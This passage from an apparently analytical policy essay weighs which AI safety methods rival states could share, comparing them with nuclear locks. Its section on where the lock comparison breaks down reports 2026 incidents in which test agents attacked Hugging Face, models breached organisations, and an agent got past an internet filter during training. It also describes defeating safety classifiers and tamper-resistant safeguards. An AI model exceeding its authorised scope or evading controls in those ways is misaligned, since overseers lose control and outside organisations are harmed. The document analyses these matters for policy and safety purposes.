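| Unfamiliar readings | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Familiar readings | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

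The detector hands over 90 of the 100 unfamiliar readings to the operator and misses the other 10. It also hands over 495 familiar readings that don't need review. Only about 15% of the handovers are justified, because familiar readings are so much more common. The operator gets roughly one handover a minute and soon learns that most are false alarms. If boredom leads the operator to approve a fifth of the justified ones without checking them properly, another 18 unfamiliar readings are missed, almost twice as many as the detector missed.

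If smoke, damage and enemy deception in war make 20% of the readings unfamiliar, the same detector misses 200 of them and hands 2,200 readings to the operator, or one every sixteen seconds. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that an operator without at least a few seconds to think will approve the system's decisions without judging them. The group wants Congress to set a minimum time, with an exception for defensive systems that have to react at once, which would cover the Patriot battery of 2003.

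The detector in this example is also better than many real ones. On OpenOOD, a widely used set of image tests, the better add-on methods for trained classifiers score an unfamiliar image as more unusual than a familiar one about 80% of the time when the two look alike. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that accurate, set to raise false alarms on 5% of familiar readings, would catch only about a third of unfamiliar ones. Detectors do much better on images that look nothing like the training data, but a decoy tank is a harder case because it resembles a real tank.

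Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar readings but overwhelms the operator with alerts, while raising it does the opposite. This is the always/never problem again, with a much worse trade-off than for a row of switches.

### A simple controller that overrides a learned one

Engineers can limit what a model is able to do without judging whether it is right. They pair a vehicle's learned controller with a simple one and prove mathematically that the simple one keeps the vehicle safe. A monitor checks every command from the learned controller. If a command would take the vehicle out of its safe region, the monitor switches to the simple controller, which brings the vehicle back.

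The switch has to come early enough. A drone moving at speed *v*, with a reaction time *t* and a maximum braking rate *a*, needs a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*

to stop. At 20 metres a second, with half a second to react and braking at 5 metres per second squared, that comes to 10 + 40 = 50 metres. The monitor must therefore take over at least 50 metres before the boundary. The guarantee holds only if the brakes work and the drone knows where it is, and an enemy who jams or fakes satellite navigation attacks the second assumption.

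The closest system in wide military use overrides human pilots. Carried by American F-16 fighters since 2014, it compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not react, perhaps after blacking out in a turn, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. It has saved more than ten pilots. The US military has also let learned controllers fly a modified F-16 in mock dogfights with safety pilots on board. In 2024 its research agency, DARPA, reported that the safety pilots had not needed to use the safety switch during the dogfights.

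This method comes closest to an environmental sensing device (ESD), which also relies only on physical motion. The method can keep a drone out of a neighbouring country or stop it from firing after a set time. But nobody can write a short, provable rule that tells a hostile truck from an ambulance, so it does not help with most targeting errors. Success could also tempt commanders to field the learned part too soon. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) mentions this form of risk compensation, in which investment in safety encourages faster deployment of less mature systems.

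### Proving what a model will do

Formal verification aims to prove that a system has a property for every input in a range. Engineers state the property precisely, for instance that a collision-avoidance program never advises "no action" when another aircraft is close and straight ahead. A computer then searches for an input that violates the property. It either finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

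In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a program to check the safety properties of 45 small neural networks that advise drones on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons, each either on or off, so in the worst case the program would have to search 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. It ruled out most of these without checking them one by one. It proved that several safety properties held and found an input that violated another. Ordinary tests could easily have missed that input.

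Later programs can handle image classifiers with millions of weights, though usually only to prove that tiny changes to a picture leave the answer the same. On the ten-category task, the best methods can prove this for fewer than half of the pictures when the changes are as large as those in the adversarial tests. The largest language models have far more weights, and it is unclear what property anyone should prove about them, since a requirement like "never helps an attacker" is not a mathematical statement.

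Mathematical proof works much better on the conventional software around a model than on the model itself. In a programme that ended in 2017, DARPA's contractors rebuilt an unmanned helicopter's software on a core program that mathematicians had proved correct. Expert hackers who were given access to one part of the system, such as the camera, could not reach the flight controls from there. A state worried about altered models could use the same method to isolate a model from the rest of a system, so that even a corrupted model could only give bad advice.

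### Keeping a model out of the wrong hands

Protecting weights is mostly like protecting warheads, with fences, guards and personnel checks. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter security for its most capable model. It required two people to approve sensitive access, a digital version of the two-person rule, and limited how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If the weights fill a terabyte and the limit is one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy them, which gives security staff time to notice.

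No company claims that this would stop a determined major power. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security. They judged that companies would need government help to reach the highest level, which is meant to withstand the most capable states.

A weapon on the battlefield is harder to guard than a data centre. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes a drone in Ukraine that can finish an attack on its own once a person has picked the target. If the drone lands intact in enemy territory, the enemy has its model. OpenAI told the Pentagon that it would keep its models in data centres and off such devices to enforce its ban on using the models to direct autonomous weapons. This also keeps the weights away from the front, but an enemy can jam the link to the data centre.

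Good security does not stop an authorised customer from misusing a model. Developers therefore add classifiers, separate programs that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. In January 2025 Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that such classifiers had cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, while the model refused only slightly more harmless requests. When Anthropic invited the public to try to get past the classifiers, four people completed all eight stages of the challenge within about a week.

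At a success rate of 4.4%, an attacker who made fifty independent attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. A late-model PAL limits repeated attempts by locking up after a few wrong codes, and a developer can close the account of a customer who keeps trying. Closing an account is the weaker limit because the customer may open another, while someone who has stolen a single warhead has no other to try.

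These classifiers run on the developer's computers, so someone who steals the weights can run the model without them. Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to remain after a theft because they change the model itself. An early approach simulated an attacker's retraining during the model's training and adjusted the weights to make the attack work poorly. Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that small changes to the attack defeated two prominent methods of this type.

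Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start has worked better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the data before training a model. The model then resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on such material, far more than earlier safeguards had, and its general abilities did not suffer. But it could still use dangerous information supplied with a question. The method is also poorly suited to military AI, because a targeting model without knowledge of targets would be useless even to its owner.

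Engineers could build a lock into AI chips so that they run only under licence. Each chip would contain a secret key, added during manufacture. The authority controlling the chips would issue a digitally signed licence for a set amount of computing. The chip would check the signature, track how much computing it had done, and stop or slow down when the licence ran out. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) worked out a more flexible version in *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees for AI compute*. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites their paper alongside a history of the permissive action link (PAL).

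Licensed chips resemble PALs more than any other AI method, since both need a code from a distant authority. But they are still proposals, and they may have to restrain their own owner, who can spend far longer taking a chip apart than a thief could spend on a stolen warhead. In October 2025, American researchers with physical access to server processors used cheap equipment to extract secret keys from the processors' protected areas. A licensed chip is also designed to act as a kill switch, so a state that feared kill switches in its warheads is unlikely to want them in its data centres.

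### Decisions reserved to people

A rule can require a person to make certain decisions, whatever the machine advises. Directive 3000.09 does this loosely. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not ban autonomous weapons. The Biden–Xi agreement is narrower and much clearer, because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and does not qualify human control with a word like "appropriate".

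NSCAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation disagree about how much a person must decide. NSCAI thinks a human who authorises an attack on a target or group of targets remains accountable even if the weapon carries out the later steps alone. It considers it unrealistic to require human approval for every step, and warns that doing so could push commanders towards cruder weapons that kill more civilians. It would instead build in points where the weapon must wait for a person, with more of them in a city than under the sea. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants fully autonomous attack to be an exception for particular missions. The disagreement is partly about facts, because NSCAI's argument depends on whether the weapon identifies targets better than the hurried person it replaces.

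Engineers can build some of these rules into hardware. The commission suggested "automated escalation tripwires", which would stop systems from escalating a conflict in certain situations until a person steps in. A designer could put a physical break in the firing circuit that only an operator can close, like the second cockpit switch on American bombers. This guarantees that a person has to act before the weapon fires, though the operator may still close the circuit without thinking.

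The rule that a human must decide is easiest to accept for nuclear launch. AI Frontiers argues that Biden and Xi agreed to it so readily because neither would have let a machine decide anyway, and cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military, none of which mentioned nuclear decisions. If that is right, the rule by itself removes little danger. An AI system that wrongly reports an incoming attack could still lead a president to launch.

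### How far each method reaches into the system

The table ranks the methods by integration, as the earlier table did for nuclear devices. The order is again a judgement, and the middle rows could swap depending on the design.

| Method | Main danger it addresses | What fitting it requires people to know |
|---|---|---|
| Rules reserving decisions to people | Both | Who decides and when, nothing about the model |
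| Test suites | Accidents | The intended use, and the system's inputs and outputs |
| Protection of weights | Theft | The computers and staff that hold the model |
| Chips under licence | Unauthorised training or use | The chip's inner design, but little about the model |
| Simple overriding controller | Accidents | How the vehicle moves and where it may go |
| Detector with handover | Accidents in unfamiliar conditions | Typical inputs, and often the model's internal signals |
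| Adversarial training | Manipulated inputs | The weights, the training data and the attacks to expect |
| Tamper-resistant safeguards | Stolen or altered models | The training process and the knowledge to leave out |
| Formal verification of the model | Accidents | Every weight, and an exact statement of what must never happen |

The most integrated nuclear safety devices and locks were also among the most effective, but this is less true of AI methods. Adversarial training changes a model's internals, yet a quarter of attacks still succeed on a toy problem, while a simple controller that needs no information about the model can reliably keep a drone inside a boundary.

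### Where the comparison with a lock breaks down

A permissive action link (PAL) only has to keep a weapon inert, and it seldom gets in the way because the weapon is meant to go unused almost every day. An AI system, however, is useful only while it acts. If a targeting aid makes 5,000 judgements a day, with one dangerous error per 10,000 on average, the chance of at least one such error each day is about 39%.

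AI safeguards are also harder to separate from the systems they protect. Bypassing a PAL requires defeating a physical mechanism, but a language model's good behaviour depends on the same weights as its abilities, and retraining can change both at once. An owner also cannot recover a stolen model as police might recover a stolen warhead. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread easily once somebody releases the weights.

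The 1968 standards also gave nuclear engineers a target. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, complain that governments have agreed no such threshold for AI, and that developers have filled the gap with their own definitions of "safety", which often mean how well a model follows its maker's intentions. Without a threshold, a supplier can call a detector that misses one reading in ten a safety device, and nobody can say that it falls short. Khlaaf and Myers West would prefer to hold military AI to the existing standards for safety-critical systems. This would probably rule out most uses of today's large models in weapons, which they would regard as the right result.

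A lock against unauthorised use requires agreement on who is authorised, and for AI it is not clear who that should be. The president controls the codes for American nuclear weapons, and the companies that make their parts have no say. The government and Anthropic had no such agreement about AI early in 2026, when the company refused to give the American military unrestricted access to its models. According to Transformer, the defence secretary responded by directing his department to label the company a supply-chain risk.

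A drone can check that an order is genuine in much the same way as a warhead checks a code, and cryptography has improved on the older method. The commander's equipment signs each order with a private key, and the drone checks the signature with a matching public key. An enemy who captures the drone finds only the public key, which cannot be used to sign orders. Each order also carries a number so that the drone can reject a recorded copy. These checks do not depend on the AI model, so they are as secure as the cryptography and the protection of the private key.

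In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) classes safeguards such as signed orders as integrity of command. He expects militaries to willingly adopt both these safeguards and limits on how much of the force one compromised computer can reach, because they protect the commander's control. He expects much more resistance to checks on the commander, such as requiring a second person's consent before a large force can act. Signed orders do not protect against a commander who stages a coup or a model that misunderstands a valid order. Authority and safety are separate problems, as they were for nuclear weapons, where the coded switch addressed the first and the strong link the second.

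Events in 2026 showed that the leading laboratories are far from solving the second problem. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 had been in contact and about 700 had joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. The same summer, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

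OpenAI tightened its controls, but in September an agent got past a filter on its internet access during training. The company then paused other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI also shelved a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

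These were accidents in the sense used here, since nobody at either company decided that the models should attack outsiders. Testing models on hacking is unusually risky, and ordinary mistakes in test setup explain part of what happened. The companies also noticed, stopped and published their findings, which is more than most weapons organisations have done. But the agents were running on their developers' own computers, watched by the people who knew them best. A rival's army would have to contain similar models on a battlefield, with less skilled staff and an enemy trying to interfere. When American officials told the Soviet Union about PALs, their own forces were already installing them, but the states that might share AI safety technology have no comparable lock for the most capable models.

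## Choosing which AI methods can be shared without strengthening the rival

Because a coded lock does not make a warhead more powerful, the loss *H* from facing a hostile power did not affect the decision to help an established nuclear rival. But many AI safety methods also make a system more useful, so sharing them can raise *H*. For example, a drone that stops mistaking ambulances for tanks endangers fewer people, but it also wastes fewer missiles.

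Let *D* be the danger from accidental and unauthorised use, and *r* the share of it that a method removes. Let *G* be the giver's loss from the rival's capability gain, meaning the improvement in the rival's useful or military AI. Sharing then pays only when

*r* × *D* > *G*

For a nuclear lock, *G* was close to zero. For AI, most of the dispute is about how large *G* is.

### Four risks in four areas of research

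Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four ways in which joint research could hurt a participant:

- It may advance the most capable AI systems everywhere.
- It may help a rival to catch up with the leader.
- It may expose other secrets. Researchers who jointly study how AI could attack a country's networks need to know how those networks work.
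- It may give a partner an opening for sabotage, such as hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

They then judge how serious each risk is in four areas of research.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Advances the rival | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
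| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification mechanisms let one state check another's claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. They carry little risk because the inspector only confirms or refutes something the owner has already declared. For example, an inspector would check whether a model was trained on a particular dataset rather than find out what data it was trained on. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let states observe one another's territory from aircraft, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

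Building the mechanism is riskier than using it. Inspectors in a data centre may notice how the owner guards it, and a partner could hide a flaw in the mechanism and use it later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in the open and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They get the lowest ratings because they mostly record what all parties already know. But if one proposed protocol, a standard for protecting model weights, helps a rival keep out thieves, it also keeps out the giver's spies.

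Infrastructure includes shared computers, which can train harmful systems as well as support safety research. Evaluations, which test what a model can do, are delicate because a tester looking for dangerous abilities has to get the best possible performance out of the model. In 2022, for example, researchers showed that language models do much better on many tasks if they work through a problem step by step. Both testers and developers who want a better product use this technique.

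The ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, and they compare risks but not benefits. This favours protocols, because sharing a document that records common knowledge carries little risk, even though the rival learns little from it. Verification is useful mainly when the two states have agreed to limit something. Confirming that a rival used no more computing than it declared does not stop its drones from misidentifying trucks.

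The areas are also very broad, so a government has to judge each method separately. "Verification", for example, covers both measuring computing power and proving mathematically what a model will do, and such a proof requires access to every weight in the model.

### The case for avoiding technical subjects

RAND argued in January 2025 that the United States would probably be safer avoiding technical cooperation with China on AI safety. One of its examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that raters would score highly, and those raters can reward loyalty to the Chinese Communist Party as easily as respect for freedom.

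RAND also warns about tests of dangerous capabilities. A test of whether a model can help hackers could be used to train a model to hack better. RAND's third example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers hope to use it to show that a system is safe enough for its purpose, but in a few cases their findings have inspired more efficient designs. These are especially valuable to developers who are short of chips, as many Chinese developers are because of American export controls.

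RAND prefers to discuss risk-management frameworks, incident reporting and "red lines", the levels of capability that call for extra caution. The United States could learn from these discussions too, since all three of the Chinese AI regulations then in force required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still debating how to do it.

Both positions favour work on protocols and caution about sharing tests for dangerous capabilities. They differ over technical work on verification, but none of RAND's three examples of harm comes from that area.

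Avoiding technical subjects also makes exchanges less useful. A common definition of an incident will not help a rival's engineers discover that their classifier fails when the camera angle changes. Some risk also remains, since RAND accepts that even some non-technical exchanges could encourage China to use AI more boldly.

### If the rival will find the method anyway

A common reply to RAND is that Chinese researchers will discover most of these methods themselves. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) wrote that Chinese systems tended to match the best American ones after some months. They thought export controls were slowing China but could not stop it, because it had plenty of skilled engineers and would eventually get more computing power.

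In September 2026, Chinese models still trailed the leading American model. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, gave the American model a score of 58 on its Intelligence Index, on the page *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. The Chinese company Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 for its best model and cited scores of 45 and 44 for two other Chinese models, SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. The similar scores of three Chinese developers suggest that the skills needed to build such models are widespread in China.

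Such scores do not measure knowledge of safety methods. RAND wrote in 2025 that the United States clearly led in technical safety research. But according to Bucknall and colleagues, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China since 2017 than with those in any other foreign country, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Bucknall and colleagues also note that human-feedback training can improve performance along with safety, citing *Safe RLHF*, a 2023 paper from Peking University. Since Chinese researchers were already publishing on the general method in 2023, it is years too late for the United States to keep it secret.

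RAND replies that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. That is a good reason to guard a new method, but a few months of reduced danger could matter too. Suppose sharing a method would reduce the danger by 2 units a month and harm the giver by 3 units a month by making the rival more capable. If the rival would have found the method in a year anyway, sharing does 24 units of good and 36 of harm. If the rival would have found it in a month, sharing does 2 units of good and 3 of harm. The shorter delay makes the decision less important, but sharing is still a mistake.

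The argument that a rival will find a method anyway supports sharing it only if the rival would find the performance improvement sooner than the safety use. If competition for customers would lead the rival's companies to the performance improvement within three months, but nobody would work out the safety use for a year, the harm from sharing falls to 9 while the benefit stays at 24. A giver should therefore look for methods that a rival's companies have little commercial reason to develop.

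### How closely safety scores follow capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether more capable models are also safer. It combined the results of 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models. It then ranked the models by this score and by their results on various safety tests, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that they are reversed, with the most capable model the least safe. For image tests, it used other groups of models and measured capability by accuracy on ordinary pictures.

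| What a high score on the safety test means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognises naturally confusing pictures | 97.9% |
| Judges everyday moral questions as people do | 82.2% |
| Gives answers that match human preferences | 78.7% |
| States its confidence accurately | 20.1% |
| Withstands small, calculated changes to pictures | −41.8% |
| Refuses harmful requests despite automated persuasion | −42.8% |
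| Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety tests that Ren and colleagues examined mostly tracked general capability. They wanted to stop companies from presenting ordinary progress as safety progress, but a government can also use their results to decide which methods to share. A rival that builds better models will improve on the tests at the top of the table without help, but will not necessarily improve on those at the bottom and may do worse. Help with resisting deliberate deception, or with stopping models from flattering their users, is therefore more likely to give the rival something it would otherwise lack.

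The figures are limited because the models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than today's. More importantly, a correlation between models does not measure a particular method's effect on one model. Engineers have to test the same model with and without the method to measure how much capability it adds.

Researchers have made such comparisons for human-feedback training. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model with this training to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size. But GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exam questions rose only from 73.7% before the training to 74.0% after it, according to OpenAI's 2023 technical report. The training made the models much more useful but added little knowledge. A rival's army needs systems that its soldiers can use, so it may gain more from usefulness than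 from knowledge.

Other methods can make a model perform worse. Adversarial training, for example, usually reduces accuracy somewhat. On the ten-category picture task, ordinary models sort more than 99% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with about 94% for the model that holds the robustness record. An army that expects decoys might accept that loss, so a method that lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures can still be militarily useful.

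### When both sides of a race get the same method

The rival's capability gain also depends on what it does with a safer system. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to be first to use a dangerous technology. Each state chooses *p*, the chance that its system will work without causing a disaster, and choosing a higher *p* slows the state down. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *η* if its rival wins safely, where *η* measures enmity. The parameter *m* measures how decisive a small lead is.

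The result is simple if the two states are equally capable and know it. Each wins half the time, so raising *p* slightly adds half of the increase to a state's payoff. But it also lowers the state's chance of winning by *m* ÷ 4 times the increase, and each unit of lost chance costs *ηp*. The two effects balance when ½ = *ηpm* ÷ 4, which gives

*p* = 2 ÷ (*ηm*)

up to a maximum of 1. Greater enmity or a more decisive race makes both states less careful. With *η* at 1 and *m* at 2.5, *p* is 0.8, so one race in five ends in disaster.

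The base model has no shared safety method, but there are two easy ways to add one. The first is to assume that the method gives every system 0.5 of safety without slowing development. Both states still want a *p* of 0.8, so they cut their own safety effort from 0.8 to 0.3 and go faster, leaving the danger unchanged. The second is to assume that the method reduces the speed lost for each unit of safety by 10%. Then *p* rises to about 0.89, because careful engineering slows each state less while losing the race is as bad as before. A filter that anyone can attach to a finished system may resemble the first method, while a tool that helps engineers find the next fault may resemble the second.

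Even the free gift raises *p* if the states are reckless. When *m* is 8, they choose a *p* of only 0.25. They can withdraw at most 0.25 of effort, so a gift of 0.5 raises *p* to 0.5. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* reports the same pattern in a related model of competing AI developers. Competition can cancel the benefit of a safety breakthrough that reaches everyone, but the breakthrough always helps if developers are already going as fast as they practically can. In that model, sharing makes matters worse only under restrictive assumptions.

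Sharing can also reveal which competitor is ahead, as when two states test their models together. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they discover they are close. On balance, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer than private knowledge does, except when small leads are very decisive. Joint evaluations could therefore lead close rivals to cut safety, a risk missing from Bucknall and colleagues' list of four.

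Sharing a method that greatly increases capability may also help the weaker state catch up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that the effect depends on how hostile the two states are. If they are only moderately hostile, the weaker state avoids a risky technology until it has caught up, so helping it catch up increases the danger. If they are bitter enemies and the weaker state is fairly capable, it will risk using an unsafe system to get ahead, and helping it catch up removes its reason to take that risk. China in 2026 is clearly a capable competitor. It is harder to judge whether its rivalry with the United States is bitter enough for the second case to apply.

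Safety research that everyone can use may help states to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that risk a common disaster whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The firms can race or keep pace with safety research. Keeping pace is better for both if the yearly risk of disaster from racing exceeds the yearly profit growth they give up. Suppose profits grow by 20% a year when both firms race. If safety research advances half as fast as the firms could, keeping pace reduces their profit growth by 10 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if the risk from racing is above about 10% a year. If safety research advances nine-tenths as fast, the threshold drops to 2%.

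Faster safety research therefore means firms lose less by holding back, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low enough, both firms may still race because each expects the other to, even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest systems for longer, since a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. This is a reason to work on verification, which shortens the time a state can cheat unnoticed.

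### Five questions to ask about a method

A government can use the nuclear cases and the evidence on capability to sort methods with five questions:

1. How closely is the method tied to the system it protects (its integration), and so how much must engineers explain?
2. How much tacit knowledge do they need to make it work?
3. How much does it improve the rival's useful or military AI?
4. What does it reveal about weaknesses in the giver's own systems?
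5. How is it likely to change where, and how often, the rival uses AI?

A large capability gain makes a method a poor choice however easy it is to explain, so the answers do not add up to a score. The first two determine whether sharing is feasible, and the third and fifth determine whether it is wise. The fourth helps the giver decide what to leave out.

The fifth question deserves more weight for AI than it had for warheads. Under the break-even rule for nuclear locks, a method that halves the errors per decision does harm if the rival then hands more than twice as many decisions to machines. A rival could pass that threshold quickly, because an army can copy a program onto thousands of drones as fast as it can build them, whereas an arsenal takes years to double.

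The table applies the questions to three methods. The entries are judgements.

| Question | Public robustness test suite | Human-feedback training | Licence-locked chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | Low: needs only inputs and outputs | High: changes the model's weights | High for the chip, low for the model |
| Tacit knowledge | Low | Moderate to high | Very high |
| Capability gain | Small, if the cases are civilian | Large in usefulness, small in knowledge | None from the lock, large from the chip |
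| Exposure of own weaknesses | Low, if built from failures of public models | Moderate: rating rules and known loopholes | High, if both sides use the same lock |
| Change in the rival's deployment | May fall after bad results | Likely to rise | Falls if the limits hold |
| Decision | Share | Do not share the details | Share the principle, not the hardware |

A robustness test suite might contain thousands of road scenes in fog, in glare or from odd angles. The rival can run it in private without describing its model to anyone. But the rival could also train its classifier on the scenes, which would make its test scores misleading and might slightly improve the classifier.

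How much a shared test suite adds to the rival's capability depends on the cases in it. Ren and colleagues' figures suggest that a suite of naturally confusing pictures would mostly measure how good the rival's vision system is. Calculated attacks on pictures test something more distinct from that general ability. A suite of camouflaged tanks would be a bad choice in any case, since it would help the rival find targets and reveal which disguises the giver takes seriously.

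The giver should also avoid building the suite from failures of its own military systems, because an attack that fools one model often fools others. Building it from models that anyone can download reveals little that a rival could not find alone.

The test suite's greatest advantage is that a bad result gives commanders a reason not to deploy a weapon, whereas a lock encourages them to trust it. The danger is that they may trust a good result too much, so the giver should publish the conditions that the suite does not cover along with the test cases.

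Human-feedback training is much less attractive to share. The general method is public, and Chinese researchers have published improvements to it. What remains is mostly practical skill, such as how to write instructions for raters and how to notice when a model has learned to get high ratings without doing the task. These skills are valuable to any company with a product to sell, so sharing them would add a lot to the rival's capabilities, and the rival already has a strong reason to develop them itself.

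The safety benefit is also uncertain, because the training makes a model do what its raters reward. Raters in a headquarters might reward answers that agree with the commander. Ren and colleagues found that more capable chat models were more likely to repeat the user's opinion. This tendency would be dangerous in a system that advises on whether an attack has begun. A state could warn its rival about this fault and describe a test for it without sharing the training methods.

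Sharing the lock on a licence-locked chip is a separate decision from sharing the chip itself. The lock adds nothing to performance, but a shipment of advanced chips would give the rival a lot of computing power even if every chip had a lock. Sharing only the lock's design avoids this, although a tamper-resistant design depends on a great deal of tacit knowledge. By Ding's reasoning, sharing it would take years of contact between the two countries' chip engineers, who might have to reveal secrets about their existing chips.

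Some proposals reduce this problem by making the lock independent of the AI chip's design. Bucknall and colleagues note that this work is at an early stage, that the devices would have to resist physical tampering, and that spot checks on chip shipments could serve as a backup. A rival that studied a shared lock closely enough to install it could also look for ways to break it. If it found one, it could exceed an agreed limit while the other side kept to it.

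A state is unlikely to accept a rival's lock on its computing unless the rival accepts the same lock. The two countries could begin by publishing the principle behind the lock and inviting each other's engineers to attack a prototype that neither uses, so that a failure would lose them only the prototype. If the lock survived, each country could build its own version. This would ease the fear of a foreign kill switch, but each side would still need a way to check that the other's version worked.

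## Ways to pass AI safety methods between rival states

A government can pass a method that is safe to share to a rival's engineers by publishing it, writing it into an international standard, letting academics from both countries develop it together, having government institutes test models side by side, or sending its own engineers to talk to the rival's. Each of these involves more contact than the one before, and closer contact conveys more of the know-how that papers leave out. American law also restricts closer contact more. It hardly restricts what anyone may read, but it can treat a private conversation with a Chinese engineer as an export.

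### Open publication

Researchers can post a paper, its code or a set of test cases for anyone to download. In 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, released its testing software, Inspect, this way. A Chinese army engineer can use it without asking anyone or admitting to a problem, much as a Soviet official could read McNaughton's speech.

The Export Administration Regulations, the American rules on technology with both civilian and military uses, exempt most technology and software published without restrictions. The exemption applies even to readers at organisations on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American items. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 put controls on the weights of the most capable AI models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in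 May 2025 that it would scrap the rule.

China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers technical data as well as goods and contains no general exemption for published research. A separate government catalogue restricts exports of certain technologies, including some speech and recommendation software. Authors must also comply with broad state secrets laws. Chinese developers still publish a great deal, including the weights of many of their best models.

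Export controls can make publishers nervous even when publication is legal. In May 2019, after the United States put the Chinese company Huawei on the Entity List, the engineers' association IEEE stopped Huawei's staff from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision within days, once the Commerce Department had clarified the rules.

Publication also leaves out most of the practical skill needed to use a method, and those who share it seldom learn whether anyone used it. Companies have commercial reasons to hold back details of their newest models, so a published safeguard may suit a model that the company has already replaced.

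### Technical standards

A standard can set out common terms and agreed test methods. American and Chinese experts both take part in the joint committee on AI at ISO, the international standards body, and an American organisation serves as the committee's secretariat. In 2023 the committee published a standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. An engineer in either country can follow it without contacting anyone in the other.

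Drafting a standard requires more contact. After the Commerce Department added Huawei to the Entity List, some American companies held back from standards meetings because a technical discussion with Huawei's staff might count as an illegal export. The department issued a rule in 2020 that allowed such discussions for standards work, and widened it in 2022, because American officials had realised that Chinese companies would write the standards if American ones stayed away.

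Standards take years to agree on, while developers replace their models every few months. Standards are also usually voluntary, and armies often ignore civilian ones. A rival may suspect that whoever drafted the standard put a weakness in it, which has happened with encryption.

### Backdoors and encryption standards

In 1977 the American government adopted a cipher called the Data Encryption Standard. Its designers at IBM had consulted code-breakers at the National Security Agency (NSA) and kept the reasoning behind part of the design secret, so outsiders suspected a backdoor. Around 1990 academic researchers discovered a powerful new attack and found that this part of the design resisted it unusually well. The secrecy had made a real improvement look like sabotage, though the NSA had also pressed for a short key that made the cipher easier to break by brute force.

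The government chose the successor differently. In 1997 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, invited anyone in the world to submit a design for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The process went as follows:

1. Designers had to publish their whole cipher, explain their choices and let everyone use it without payment if it won.
2. NIST accepted fifteen candidates in 1998, and cryptographers around the world, including the rival designers, tried to break them.
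3. In 1999 it cut the list to five, and the attacks continued.
4. In 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which was also the favourite in a poll at the final conference.

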